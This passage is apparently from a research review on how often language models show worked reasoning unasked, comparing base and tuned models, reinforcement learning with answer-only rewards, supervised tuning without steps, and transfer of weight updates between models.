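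The clearest case is Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025), a paper on training models to reason without labelled answers, cites Qwen's technical report as saying that the pre-training data mixed web text with question-answer pairs written by tuned Qwen2 models. The Qwen2.5 base models could follow an instruction to put the final answer in a box, while Llama 3 base models gave inconsistent answers and failed to learn under the same training. The paper attributes the difference to the pre-training data, but this is a hypothesis, since the two families differ in many other ways. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), which applied reinforcement learning to ten base models, also warns that Qwen2.5 may not represent base models in general, because it has already learned to follow instructions from synthetic pre-training data.

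Liu and colleagues found an odd pattern of scores that fits this account. The base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 69.0% on MATH-500 when the prompt contained only the question. Its score fell to 61.6% with four solved examples, and to 50.6% with a chat template that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Liu and colleagues suspect its developers trained it on questions joined directly to their answers, which would make a bare question the prompt most like its training data.

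They did not count worked answers, but a score of 69% from a model of this size is hard to explain without them. When Ariel and colleagues forced 29 tuned models to answer directly, the median score on the numeric problems in MATH-500 was 22%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was therefore almost certainly writing steps unasked, with no instruction tuning in the usual sense. If a researcher tuned this model and found no rise in *s*, the result would be weak evidence about what tuning does to a model that answers directly beforehand.

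OLMo's developers publish their pre-training data, so outsiders can search it. In one OLMo corpus, Chan and colleagues found passages containing faulty reasoning, written out as teaching examples, including a common mistake about supply and demand and a wrong solution to a Bayesian inference problem. The corpus therefore contains reasoning in full sentences, but two examples are too few to establish how common it is. The evidence on Llama 3 is indirect, because it comes from the models' behaviour rather than their data.

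Of the six models Liu and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least likely to answer a bare question, so it may be closer to the older idea of a base model. But when given a template with an instruction to think before answering, it wrote long solutions and sometimes stopped to correct itself with words such as "wait". A base model can evidently have the ability to show its working without using it unprompted.

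### Gemma-2-9B before and after tuning

A direct comparison needs a base model and its tuned version. Jia and Mu ran a small one with Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, to find out whether the base version would suit their experiment on planted errors. They gave it 50 questions from each of three sources: GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects. They tried each set without examples and with three worked examples in the prompt.

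| | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the tuned model | 86.5% | 74.8% | 57.9% |
| Accuracy of the base model, no examples | 50% | 16% | 8% |
| Accuracy of the base model, three examples | 76% | 70% | 36% |
| Base replies with at least three steps, no examples | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Base replies with at least three steps, three examples | 0% | 0% | 22% |

The examples closed about 70% of the accuracy gap on GSM8K, over 90% on MMLU and just over half on BIG-Bench Hard. But by Jia and Mu's count, they had almost no effect on the format. Jia and Mu conclude that instruction tuning is what reliably produces the numbered steps their method needs.

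That conclusion is narrow. The count missed working written in ordinary sentences and required at least three steps, although some GSM8K problems take only two. The accuracy figures for the tuned model come from the main experiment, which used 879 GSM8K questions instead of 50. The table also doesn't give the tuned model's share of stepped replies, so half of the format comparison is missing.

The main experiment partly fills this gap. The tuned model's accuracy corresponds to 760 correct answers out of 879, and Jia and Mu also report 760 correct answers with at least three steps. Either every correct answer had at least three steps, or the accuracy figure counts only the answers that did. But the experiment was designed to collect written reasoning, so the result doesn't show what the tuned model would have done unasked.

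The base model's score without examples may be more informative. It got 50% of the GSM8K problems right, about twice the average for the tuned models that Ariel and colleagues forced to answer directly. Suppose that its direct answers were right 24% of the time, like theirs, and its worked answers 76% of the time, like its own replies after three examples. Then

0.50 = 0.76*s* + 0.24(1 − *s*)

which gives *s* = 0.5. On these assumptions, the base model was already showing its working on about half of the problems, while the step count recorded none.

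This is a very rough estimate. With 50 questions, the 95% interval for the score alone runs from 37% to 63%, and Gemma's direct answers may be better or worse than average. If the prompt included a request for steps, the estimate also doesn't measure unrequested working. A judge could settle the question with little effort by reading the 50 replies.

### What tuned models do when nobody asks for steps

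The habit was already visible in early ChatGPT, as Chen and colleagues found when they gave it arithmetic problems with no instruction and then sent back its reply with a request for the final number. They give no exact rate for how often it wrote steps, but the scores suggest that it usually did:

| Prompt to ChatGPT | GSM8K | MultiArith | Joining the last letters of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and a cue such as "the answer is" | 44.0% | 79.0% | 1.0% |
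| Question alone | 75.8% | 91.8% | 2.6% |
| Question and "Let's think step by step" | 74.4% | 96.0% | 70.4% |

Asking ChatGPT for steps didn't improve its results on GSM8K, presumably because it already wrote them unasked. On the letter task, asking helped enormously. ChatGPT could do that task step by step but didn't unless asked, so its habit of showing steps covered arithmetic but not every problem where steps would help. Chen and colleagues therefore suspected that its tuning data contained worked arithmetic.

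In one of the replies they print, to a problem about a boxer's punches, ChatGPT wrote each calculation twice, once inside double angle brackets. The solutions in GSM8K's training set use this unusual notation to mark arithmetic for a calculator. ChatGPT had almost certainly seen such solutions, but we can't tell from the notation whether it saw them in pre-training or in tuning.

Three years later, Ariel and colleagues measured the long-answer share, *w*, across 29 open models, using a 16-token limit and prompts that differed in their instructions about showing working.

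| What the prompt said | Average *w* on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Nothing about working | 1.00 |
| Give the final answer alone | 0.43 |
| Do not show any working under any circumstances | 0.33 |
| Give the final answer alone, after five examples with bare answers | 0.04 |

When the format was left open, almost every reply from every model was long. The judge did not read these replies, so the share with actual steps is unknown, but there is indirect evidence that it was high. Ariel and colleagues ranked the models by how much each gained from a request for steps, first compared with open replies and then compared with forced direct answers. Between the two rankings, 49.8% of pairs of models changed order, which is about what chance would produce. This is expected if the models were already writing steps in their open replies, because the request would then add little.

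The 43% needs more care because it averages very different models and counts long replies, whether or not they show working. On GSM8K, some models almost never gave a long reply when the prompt asked for the answer alone, while others always did. About 63% of the long replies contained a step, so perhaps 28% of all the replies were worked answers. If the same share of long replies contained a step when the prompt forbade working, around a fifth of all replies to that prompt still showed some working.

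Size does not explain the variation. *w* was 27% for the Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters and 41% for the one with 70 billion, but below 1% for Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion. It was 76% for Qwen4-Max, the most accurate model in the study on maths, and below 1% for two of the three Qwen3.5 models. *w* also depends on the type of problem. For DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, it was 10% on GSM8K and 39% on the harder MATH-500.

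A model that habitually shows its working may still have a low *w* under these prompts. Instruction tuning teaches models to follow requests as well as to write full answers, and the two conflict when a prompt asks for the answer alone. The Mistral and Qwen3.5 models may simply follow requests more closely. Base models haven't been trained to follow requests, so in a comparison with one, the open prompt is a better measure of the habit, and the strict prompt is a better measure of how firmly the habit is fixed.

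*Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (Singh, Le and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3-4B Instruct and Qwen3-4B Thinking, which share an architecture and a pre-training corpus but had different post-training. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, the Instruct model's median reply was 254 tokens when the prompt didn't mention reasoning and 6 when it asked for only the answer. The Thinking model averaged 575 tokens per reply on 500 GSM8K problems even when the prompt told it not to reason.

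Part of that difference comes from the Thinking model's chat template, which automatically opens a block for reasoning. Singh and colleagues therefore closed the block themselves, with a made-up note that the thinking was finished. The model still wrote a median of 1,012 tokens after the closed block when given a StrategyQA question and no instruction about reasoning. It gave short answers only when the closed block came with a request for the answer alone. Both models had the same pre-training, so post-training must explain why one was so much more persistent in writing out its reasoning.

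### Did tuning create the habit, expose it or copy it?

There are three common explanations for why tuned models show their working unasked. Tuning may have created a habit the base model lacked. It may have exposed an existing habit by making the opening words of a worked answer more probable. Or the model may have copied the habit from worked solutions in its tuning data. The third explanation is about where the habit came from, so it is compatible with either of the others. For example, tuning on a few thousand worked solutions could be what makes a model favour worked answers it could already produce.

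Wang and Zhou's results count against the strong claim that instruction tuning creates the habit of showing working from nothing, at least for grade-school problems. PaLM-2 Large and Mistral-7B already had worked replies among their ten branches before tuning. But a base model gives some tiny probability to almost any text, so the difference between creating a habit and exposing one is a matter of degree. A claim that tuning exposed a habit should therefore come with a threshold, such as a worked reply among the top ten branches for most problems.

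Exposure also leaves something unexplained. If tuning did nothing except bring worked replies to the front, then branching should help the base model a lot and the tuned model very little, and the two should end up with similar scores. Wang and Zhou tried it on both versions of Mistral-7B:

| | Greedy decoding | Most confident of ten branches |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, base | 9.9% | 25.1% |
| GSM8K, tuned | 31.2% | 38.2% |
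| MultiArith, base | 14.3% | 45.7% |
| MultiArith, tuned | 37.8% | 66.5% |

On GSM8K the base model gained more, but the tuned model still led by 13 points. On MultiArith both gained about 30 points and the lead barely shrank. The tuned model was evidently still giving direct answers to many problems it could have solved in steps, as Wang and Zhou also noticed when they read some of its replies. Tuning must also have done more than change the order of the replies, perhaps by making the steps more accurate.

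These comparisons cannot separate exposure from copying, because the tuning that Wang and Zhou have in mind already included many worked solutions. To separate them, a researcher would have to tune three copies of one base model on examples that differ only in their maths responses, with worked solutions in one set, bare answers in another and no maths in the third. If *s* rises only in the first copy, the model is imitating its data. If *s* also rises in the copy that saw no maths, the cause is something more general about learning to answer requests.

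Counting worked answers to the same open prompt before and after tuning would be enough to show whether the habit is new. None of the studies described here did this. Ariel and colleagues tested no base models, Wang and Zhou gave no rate for greedy replies, and Jia and Mu published a step count for only one of their two versions. The choice of base model would matter a great deal, because *s* may already be too high to rise in Qwen2.5-Math. A model with open pre-training data would be a better choice, because the researcher could check which solved problems it had seen.

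Comparing a base model with an ordinary release would not isolate the effect of instruction tuning, even with a perfect count, because most releases have also had preference training or reinforcement learning. Yeom and colleagues used two diffusion models from the same family, among others, that could help to separate these stages. LLaDA-8B-Instruct had supervised tuning after pre-training, and LLaDA-1.5 adds preference training. Testing both alongside the LLaDA base model would help to show which stage is responsible, though only for diffusion models.

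Results from reinforcement learning need particular caution because it can lengthen replies for reasons unrelated to working. Liu and colleagues found one such reason in GRPO, a popular training method. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, then makes those that score above the group's average more probable and the rest less so. It also divides each answer's effect on training by the answer's length. A wrong answer of 400 tokens receives a quarter of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens does, so training tends to make wrong answers longer. When Liu and colleagues removed the division, wrong answers stopped growing in this way. A model trained with the original method could show a rising *w* partly because its wrong answers had become longer, whether or not it had started to show its working on more problems.

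## Can worked answers appear when the training data contain none?

Reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers can make worked answers more common without showing the model any examples of working, provided that the model already writes some and that these are correct more often than its direct answers. It is less certain that instruction tuning on data without maths can do the same. Tuning a base model on poems makes it better at following many kinds of requests, but the researchers who found this did not check whether it also began to show its working. Some tuning makes a model stop writing out its reasoning.

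### Tuning on responses alone, or on poems

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, John Hewitt and colleagues tested the base models Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B. They included OLMo because its developers had not deliberately put instruction data into its pre-training, whereas nobody outside Meta could be sure of that for Llama.

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* starts with LIMA, a set of 1,030 varied requests with good responses, and deletes the requests. Training on the remaining responses could teach a model what good responses look like, but not which response belongs to which request. In a blog post about the paper, Hewitt recalls expecting the trained model to produce nonsense.

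The test was AlpacaEval, in which a language model picks the better of two responses to the same request, with a correction for length. The comparison was always with the same base model tuned on LIMA in the normal way, so a win rate of 50% would mean that the two models were equally good.

| Tuning data | Win rate, Llama-2-7B | Win rate, OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
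| LIMA responses without the requests | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Maths word problems with solutions | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

(The paper's introduction gives 23.7% for the poetry-tuned Llama, but its full results assign that figure to maths.)

Tuning on responses alone seems to work because base models can already match responses to requests. Llama-2-7B gave a request's own response a higher probability than a response to some other request 80.4% of the time before any tuning, and 77.4% of the time after normal tuning. The base model fell short because it gave other kinds of text, such as further questions, a higher probability than any good response.

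The narrow tasks produced lower win rates, but the results are more surprising because a poem is the wrong kind of response to nearly every test request. A model tuned only on poems still wrote recipes and biographies when asked for them. The exception was models tuned on chess, which answered almost everything with a chess game.

The maths data came from GSM8K and included full solutions, so that row doesn't show worked answers appearing without worked examples in the training data. The maths-tuned model copied GSM8K's style when a request closely resembled a GSM8K problem. Otherwise it wrote fairly ordinary responses, such as a recipe for tiramisu, though many ended with four hash signs and a number, as every GSM8K solution does.

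These win rates measure instruction following in general. Hewitt and colleagues report no maths scores and no count of worked answers, so we don't know what the poetry-tuned model would do with the cafeteria problem. It might write out the subtraction and the addition, or just state a number in one sentence, and either would count as following the instruction.

### Three handwritten rules

In their last experiment, Hewitt and colleagues left Llama-2-7B's weights alone and adjusted its next-token probabilities with three rules:

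- make stopping more likely as the response gets longer
- raise or lower the probabilities of 15 tokens by fixed amounts, for example making "I" and "should" less likely and line breaks more likely
- make any token already used in the response less likely

With all three rules, the base model's win rate rose from 2.4% to 24.4%, about as high as with tuning on the best narrow task. Removing any one rule lowered it to between 10% and 16%. Hewitt doubts that tuning on a narrow task teaches a model these particular rules, but the result shows that a very simple change can be enough to produce a gain this large.

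None of the rules concerns steps, and two would probably make worked answers less likely. In a worked solution to the cafeteria problem, the number 3 appears twice, as the result of 23 − 20 and at the start of 3 + 6. The penalty on used tokens would cut the likelihood of the second 3, relative to unused tokens, to about a fifth. The rule about stopping also makes short responses more likely. A model can therefore become much better at following instructions while *s*, its share of worked answers, stays low.

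### How a reward for the answer selects for working

Reinforcement learning can raise *s* more directly. In its simplest form, a model answers many problems, a program keeps the replies whose final answers are correct, and the model trains on those replies. This method uses no human-written worked examples and rewards only correct final answers, not the steps.

A hypothetical model shows its working in 10% of its replies. It gets 80% of its worked answers right, but only 10% of its direct ones. Out of 1,000 replies, 100 are worked, of which 80 are correct, and 900 are direct, of which 90 are correct. The program keeps only the 170 correct replies, and 80 of them, or 47%, are worked. If the model learns to write worked answers in that proportion, the same selection in the next round raises their share of the kept replies to 88%.

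| | Share of worked answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 17% |
| After one round | 47% | 43% |
| After two rounds | 88% | 71% |
| After three rounds | 98% | 79% |

The score more than quadruples in two rounds even though neither kind of answer has become any more accurate. Each round follows the rule

new odds of a worked answer = old odds × (accuracy of worked answers / accuracy of direct answers)

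where the odds are *s*/(1 − *s*). Here the odds grow eightfold each time, so even a model that started with one worked answer in a thousand would reach 80% after four rounds. A model that never wrote any would stay at zero. The rule also works in reverse. If a model's steps lead it astray, as they did in the small models that Wei and colleagues tested, then the same reward makes worked answers rarer.

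In real training, both accuracies change as the model learns, and the model may not reproduce the proportions exactly. But the example shows why a reward that doesn't depend on the steps can still favour showing them.

### The parity experiments

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) studied this process on a task simple enough to analyse fully. They trained small transformers from scratch to multiply a row of numbers, each +1 or −1. The product is called the parity of the row. Short training sequences gave only the final product, while long ones gave the running product after each number. For the row −1, +1, −1, the short answer is +1 and the long answer is −1, −1, +1. Each step of the long answer is easy to learn, but learning to give the product of 50 numbers in a single step is extremely hard.

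When a quarter of the training sequences were long, the models learned to write long answers about a quarter of the time, and got them right. Their short answers were guesses, right half the time. With random sampling, a model's accuracy was therefore

*p* × 100% + (1 − *p*) × 50%

where *p* is the share of long sequences in the training data. That gives 62.5% when *p* is 0.25. With greedy decoding, however, the same models wrote only short answers and scored about 50%, even after training on millions of sequences.

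Greedy decoding hid the long answers whenever *p* was below about a third, and a short calculation explains the threshold. A long answer always begins with the first number in the row. A short answer begins with the final product, which the model can't predict, so it matches the first number half the time. Once the model has written the first number, it can continue or stop:

- probability of continuing = 2*p*/(1 + *p*)
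- probability of stopping = (1 − *p*)/(1 + *p*)

Continuing is more likely than stopping only if 2*p* > 1 − *p*, that is, if *p* > 1/3. At *p* = 0.25, the model stops with probability 0.6, and greedy decoding always stops.

Tsilivis and colleagues then switched to reinforcement learning. Accuracy under greedy decoding rose from chance to 100% after relatively few samples, while the answers grew from 1 token to 50. This happened with several training methods, and in most cases rewarding only the last token was enough. Long answers were right twice as often as short ones, so the odds of a long answer should double each round. If 25% of answers are long at the start, one doubling of the odds raises the share to 40%, which is past the threshold, but if only 1% are long, it takes six doublings to pass it.

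The decoding method can affect measurements of *s*. A rise from 25% to 40% in sampled answers can look like a jump from none to all under greedy decoding. A researcher who used only greedy decoding would then wrongly conclude that training had created the habit of showing working, when the base model already did so in some sampled answers.

The researchers also proved that this two-stage training learns parity efficiently in a simplified linear model, unless long sequences are exponentially rare in the data. The proof uses a reward that checks the intermediate products as well as the answer, so it does not strictly cover a reward for the answer alone. The experiments do cover that case.

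They saw much the same pattern on harder problems. They trained a model to multiply two five-digit numbers, using data in which a quarter of the examples showed the working. Its greedy accuracy stayed near zero until reinforcement learning began, then rose rapidly as its answers got longer. They also tuned the base model Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K solutions after removing the working from 95% of them. Early in reinforcement learning, it wrote mostly short answers. Later it consistently wrote out its steps, and its score caught up with a model tuned on full solutions. The reward in this case checked the format as well as the answer.

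In each of these experiments, the model had seen some worked examples before reinforcement learning began. The results therefore show that reward can make worked answers common, but not that it can produce them in a model that has seen none.

### Which format wins

Long answers to the parity task were always right, so there was little doubt that training would favour them. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) studied a case where the outcome was harder to predict. They pre-trained models from scratch on mathematical text and sets of solved problems in different formats. TinyGSM has solutions written as Python code, OpenMathInstruct1 has code in another style, and OpenMathInstruct2 has solutions in ordinary prose. The researchers then rewarded the models for correct answers to GSM8K training problems, and tracked each format's accuracy and its share of answers on the test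 set.

A model with 150 million parameters switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format during its first pass through the problems, when its score rose most. The share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell slightly by the end of training. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, it still wrote some solutions in prose and scored about the same on a single attempt.

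The most accurate format usually became dominant, as the odds rule predicts. In one run, 62% of the model's solutions were initially in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, but TinyGSM's was more accurate and became dominant. But when Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pre-training, that style became dominant despite being less accurate at the start, and the final score was lower. A model with 1 billion parameters switched to prose, which had been its rarest format and was less accurate than TinyGSM's code. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models are better able to solve problems in natural language. The odds rule would not predict such a switch because it assumes fixed accuracies, while a format that is less accurate at first can improve faster during training.

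Zhao and colleagues also tried a method close to the invented example, in which they kept the correct replies from 64 attempts at each problem and tuned the model on them. The model shifted only mildly towards one format. They think this is because they restarted from the original base model for each round of tuning, so the shift had little chance to build up.

*Echo Chamber* shows that rewarding a model for its answers can turn a mixture of formats into a single one. All of those formats contain working, as code or prose, so the study did not test worked answers against direct ones.

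Later research suggests that reinforcement learning need not make a model settle on a single method. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic puzzles with unfamiliar symbols for the numbers. In some puzzles the model had to find the result of a list of operations, and in others it had to find the starting number from the result. The tuning data solved each puzzle either forwards or backwards, chosen at random. Forward solutions suit the first type of puzzle and backward solutions suit the second, so the tuned model scored only about 80%, often because it had picked the wrong method. Reinforcement learning on longer puzzles then raised its accuracy to at least 95% on both types, mainly because it learned which method to use for each. Models tuned on only one method levelled off at 50% to 60%.

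The model used each method about as often as the training puzzles suited it. When 90% of the training puzzles suited forward solutions, about 90% of the model's solutions were forward. If the same holds for direct and worked answers, a model trained on a mixture of easy and hard problems might learn to answer the easy ones directly and show its working on the hard ones. Its *s* would then depend partly on the difficulty of the test set.

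### Tuning that removes the working

In supervised tuning, the model imitates the responses in its data whether or not steps would have helped, so responses without working can teach it to leave the working out.

The early evidence is mostly about accuracy. Chung and colleagues (*Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, 2022) made Flan-PaLM by tuning Google's PaLM models on a large collection of tasks, with and without nine datasets of worked answers. When prompted to reason step by step, the models did worse on problems than before tuning if those datasets were left out, and better if they were included.

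Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (*On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2024) tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on medical and common-sense questions with no reasoning in the answers. When the prompt asked for steps, accuracy on GSM8K fell in all three models, and tuning generally harmed smaller models more. They also cut the models' reasoning short to see whether the final answer changed. On average, tuning made the answers depend less on the written steps, especially in the smaller models. They had also planned to tune on GSM8K without steps, but training on answers alone did not improve accuracy, so they restored the steps.

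Both studies' prompts asked for steps, so neither shows how often a tuned model would have written them unasked. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) came much closer to measuring that in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*. They took four reasoning models, which have had extra training to write their thinking in a marked block before the answer, and tuned them on 2,674 chemistry questions whose answers had no such block. They then counted the complete, non-empty blocks in the models' replies. The GSM8K prompts asked for the final answer in a box, but not for reasoning.

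| Qwen3-8B on 256 GSM8K problems | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with a valid reasoning block | 98% | 60% |
| Accuracy of all replies | 95% | 80% |
| Accuracy of replies with a valid block | 97% | 98% |

The model was as accurate as before when it wrote out its reasoning, but it did so less often. For the overall score to be 80%, the replies without a valid reasoning block must have been right only a little over half the time. The missing reasoning may not explain the whole difference, because the model may have left it out more often on problems it would have got wrong anyway.

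On chemistry, Qwen3-8B stopped producing valid blocks while its score rose from 29% to over 50%, so anyone who looked only at the score would have seen an improvement.

A reply without a reasoning block may still show steps in the answer itself. The tuned models may have learned to do this, because the chemistry answers in the tuning data began with an explanation. Twist and colleagues counted reasoning blocks rather than steps, so we can't tell how far *s* fell.

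Some of the loss came from a formatting detail. By default, Qwen3-8B's training text includes an empty reasoning block when an example has no reasoning, so the model is trained to write one. When the researchers left those empty tokens out of the error calculation, the model kept most of its reasoning on GSM8K and still improved at chemistry. But including the empty block was safer for a version of Llama trained on another model's reasoning, which kept valid blocks in all of its GSM8K replies with the empty block in the training text and in 58% without it.

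Training on worked examples doesn't guarantee that a model will keep showing its working. Adding reasoning written by GPT-5 mini to the training examples worked very well for two of the models and didn't harm a third, but Olmo-3-7B's share of valid blocks on GSM8K fell to 22%, mostly because the model stopped before finishing its reasoning.

### What decides whether *s* rises or falls

Reinforcement learning can increase worked answers only if the model already produces some successful ones to reward. In the hardest of the multiplication experiments by Tsilivis and colleagues, which used seven-digit numbers and showed working in 10% of the examples, the model never learned to use the worked examples, and reinforcement learning did not fix this. On the parity task, starting reinforcement learning too early sometimes made the answers longer without making them correct, so a rise in *s* does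 not guarantee a better score.

The training problems also need to include some easy ones. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, analysed a puzzle with two chains of linked points, in which a model must find the end of the chain it starts on. A simple transformer rewarded only for the right endpoint learns to follow the chain link by link if enough training puzzles start near the end. If every puzzle starts far from the end, the untrained model moves back and forth between the chains and finishes on either one about equally often. Good steps are then rewarded hardly more often than bad ones, so learning takes exponentially long.

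The same researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of equations, again rewarding the final answer and the required output format. It scored 52.9% on the hardest problems after training on those alone, and 96.2% after training on a mixture of difficulties. They measured accuracy and did not compare how often the model showed its working. Training only on very easy problems failed to prepare the model for the hard ones. If direct answers are already right, there is no reason for worked answers to become more common.

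Researchers still disagree about how much the starting model must already be able to do. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a prominent view that reinforcement learning mainly makes existing successful behaviour more likely. Krishnamurthy and colleagues likewise saw no new methods emerge. But Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found that a trained Qwen3-4B could simplify logic circuits within 16 attempts in ways that the original model rarely managed in 1,024. They conclude that training built a reliable strategy from weak components already in the original model. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that reinforcement learning extended reasoning to new contexts only after some minimal exposure to them in pre-training. The dispute hardly matters for grade-school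 maths, because worked answers were already among the less likely replies of even older base models.

For supervised tuning, the similarity between the tuning data and the test problems seems to matter most. Hewitt's maths-tuned model used GSM8K's style mainly on requests that looked like GSM8K problems. When Twist and colleagues tuned Qwen3-8B on maths solutions without reasoning blocks, the model rapidly stopped producing the blocks on GSM8K but kept far more of them on programming problems. Tuning on programming answers did the most damage on programming problems. So tuning on bare answers to maths problems is probably the surest way to stop a model from showing its working on maths. If the model were tuned on poems instead, the format of its maths answers would depend largely on what it learned in pre-training.

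## Can the shift be produced by adding or editing weights, with no training?

Editing weights can make a small base model show its working on nearly every grade-school maths problem. In the one experiment that counted how often this happened, the edited model's lead in accuracy disappeared once the unedited model was also asked for steps. Adding the weight changes from one model's instruction tuning to another model can also raise maths scores, sometimes by more than 20 points. The researchers measured only the scores, not how often the models showed their working. Many of their prompts already showed or requested steps, so showing more working is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

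### Adding one model's update to another

To transfer an update, a researcher multiplies the difference between a tuned model and its base by a number λ, then adds the result to a different base model:

new model = base B + λ × (tuned A − base A)

If tuning moved a weight in model A from 0.50 to 0.47, and the matching weight in model B is 0.52, the new weight with λ = 1 is 0.49.

Model B needs a matching weight for each of A's, so the two models must have the same number of layers and the same layer sizes. Matching sizes aren't enough, because units within a layer can swap places without changing what the model does, as long as their connections move with them. If two models start from different random weights, the twelfth unit of a layer might respond to digits in one and to the end of a question in the other. An update meant for the first would then alter the wrong behaviour in the second.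 Models developed from the same earlier model mostly keep their units in the same places, which is why researchers usually transfer updates between such models.

Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights*, transferred weight updates from Ministral 3 to a related model, Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion. The models' vocabularies are the same size, but 14 token numbers stand for different tokens, so they had to leave those entries out of the transfer. Number 11, for instance, is padding in Ministral and the end of a turn in Nemotron.

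### Transfers between versions of Llama

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) report the best-known results in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*. They swapped updates between the 8-billion-weight versions of Meta's Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1. The Instruct models had preference training as well as instruction tuning, so the updates combine the two.

| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
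| Llama 3.0 base | 55.6% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.0 base with the 3.1 update | 82.8% | 44.7% |
| Llama 3.0 Instruct | 81.1% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.1 base | 56.6% | 19.3% |
| Llama 3.1 base with the 3.0 update | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 86.5% | 50.3% |

On GSM8K, a borrowed update worked about as well as the model's own. On MATH, the larger set of competition problems from which MATH-500 comes, the score depended far more on the update than on the base model. Llama 3.0 scored 28.8% with its own update and 44.7% with the one from Llama 3.1, while Llama 3.1 did much worse with Llama 3.0's update than with its own. Both updates produce assistants that presumably show their working, so the 16-point difference on Llama 3.0 probably comes from something else, such as better maths data in the later tuning.

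The prompts are also evidence against format as the main explanation. Each GSM8K question followed eight worked examples and each MATH question followed four, and a base model given eight worked solutions will usually write out its own.

Lin and colleagues don't report how many answers showed working, but we can estimate whether a change in format alone could explain the gain. Suppose the Llama 3.0 base model got 24% of its direct answers right, about the average that Ariel and colleagues found when they forced tuned models to answer directly. Suppose also that its worked answers were already 82.8% accurate, matching the updated model's overall score. To score only 55.6% overall, the base model would have had to answer 46% of the problems directly, which seems very unlikely given the eight examples in its prompt. The update probably made the steps more accurate, or helped the model end with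 an answer that the marking program could read.

Lin and colleagues also separated the stages of tuning, using Tülu 3, an open model built on Llama 3.1 with a public checkpoint after each stage. When they added the update from supervised tuning alone to the Llama 3.0 base model, its GSM8K score rose from 55.6% to 71.8%. The score was 81.1% with the update that also included preference training, and 85.1% with the update from all three stages, the last of which was reinforcement learning. Supervised tuning, which is instruction tuning in the narrow sense, therefore accounted for just over half of the gain.

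Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*, used the same arithmetic to add the Llama 3 update to Llama 3.1. The scores of the model with 8 billion weights rose from 50.0% to 78.5% on GSM8K and from 11.3% to 28.9% on MATH. The GSM8K score of the model with 70 billion weights rose from 1.3% to 92.3%.

That last gain can't be mostly in ability, because the much weaker 8-billion-weight base model scored 50.0% on the same test. The larger base model probably gave replies that the marking program couldn't read or that never reached an answer. The update evidently fixed this, but the score doesn't show whether the replies contained steps before the update.

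Cao and colleagues also varied λ from 0.5 to 1.5. Scores changed little over this range and mostly peaked near 1. Testing smaller values would reveal more about format, because under greedy decoding a model switches from direct to worked answers once the worked opening becomes more probable. For example, if an update steadily raised the log odds of starting with an explanation from −2 at λ = 0 to 3 at λ = 1, the model would switch at λ = 0.4, just below the range they tested. Measuring *s*, the share of worked answers, at several values of λ between 0 and 1 would show whether the format changes before the score does.

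### When a transfer fails

Lin and colleagues tested when transfers work by using five checkpoints from the pre-training of OLMo 2 7B as separate base models. Checkpoints 1 to 3 came from the main phase of pre-training, after 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps. Checkpoints 4 and 5 came 6,000 and 12,000 steps into a second phase, which used higher-quality text and more material on science and maths. They tuned each checkpoint on the same set of about 220,000 maths examples, then added each resulting update to the other four checkpoints. The table gives GSM8K scores in per cent.

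| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 | Checkpoint 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Update from 1 | – | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| Update from 2 | 19.0 | – | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| Update from 3 | 14.3 | 25.0 | – | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| Update from 4 | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | – | 77.1 |
| Update from 5 | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | – |
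| Its own tuning | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

Transferring an update gave results close to those of ordinary tuning only between checkpoints 4 and 5. Checkpoint 5 did slightly better with the update from checkpoint 4 than with its own. The updates from checkpoints 1 and 2 made the two later models much worse, lowering checkpoint 5's score from 65.5% to below 20%.

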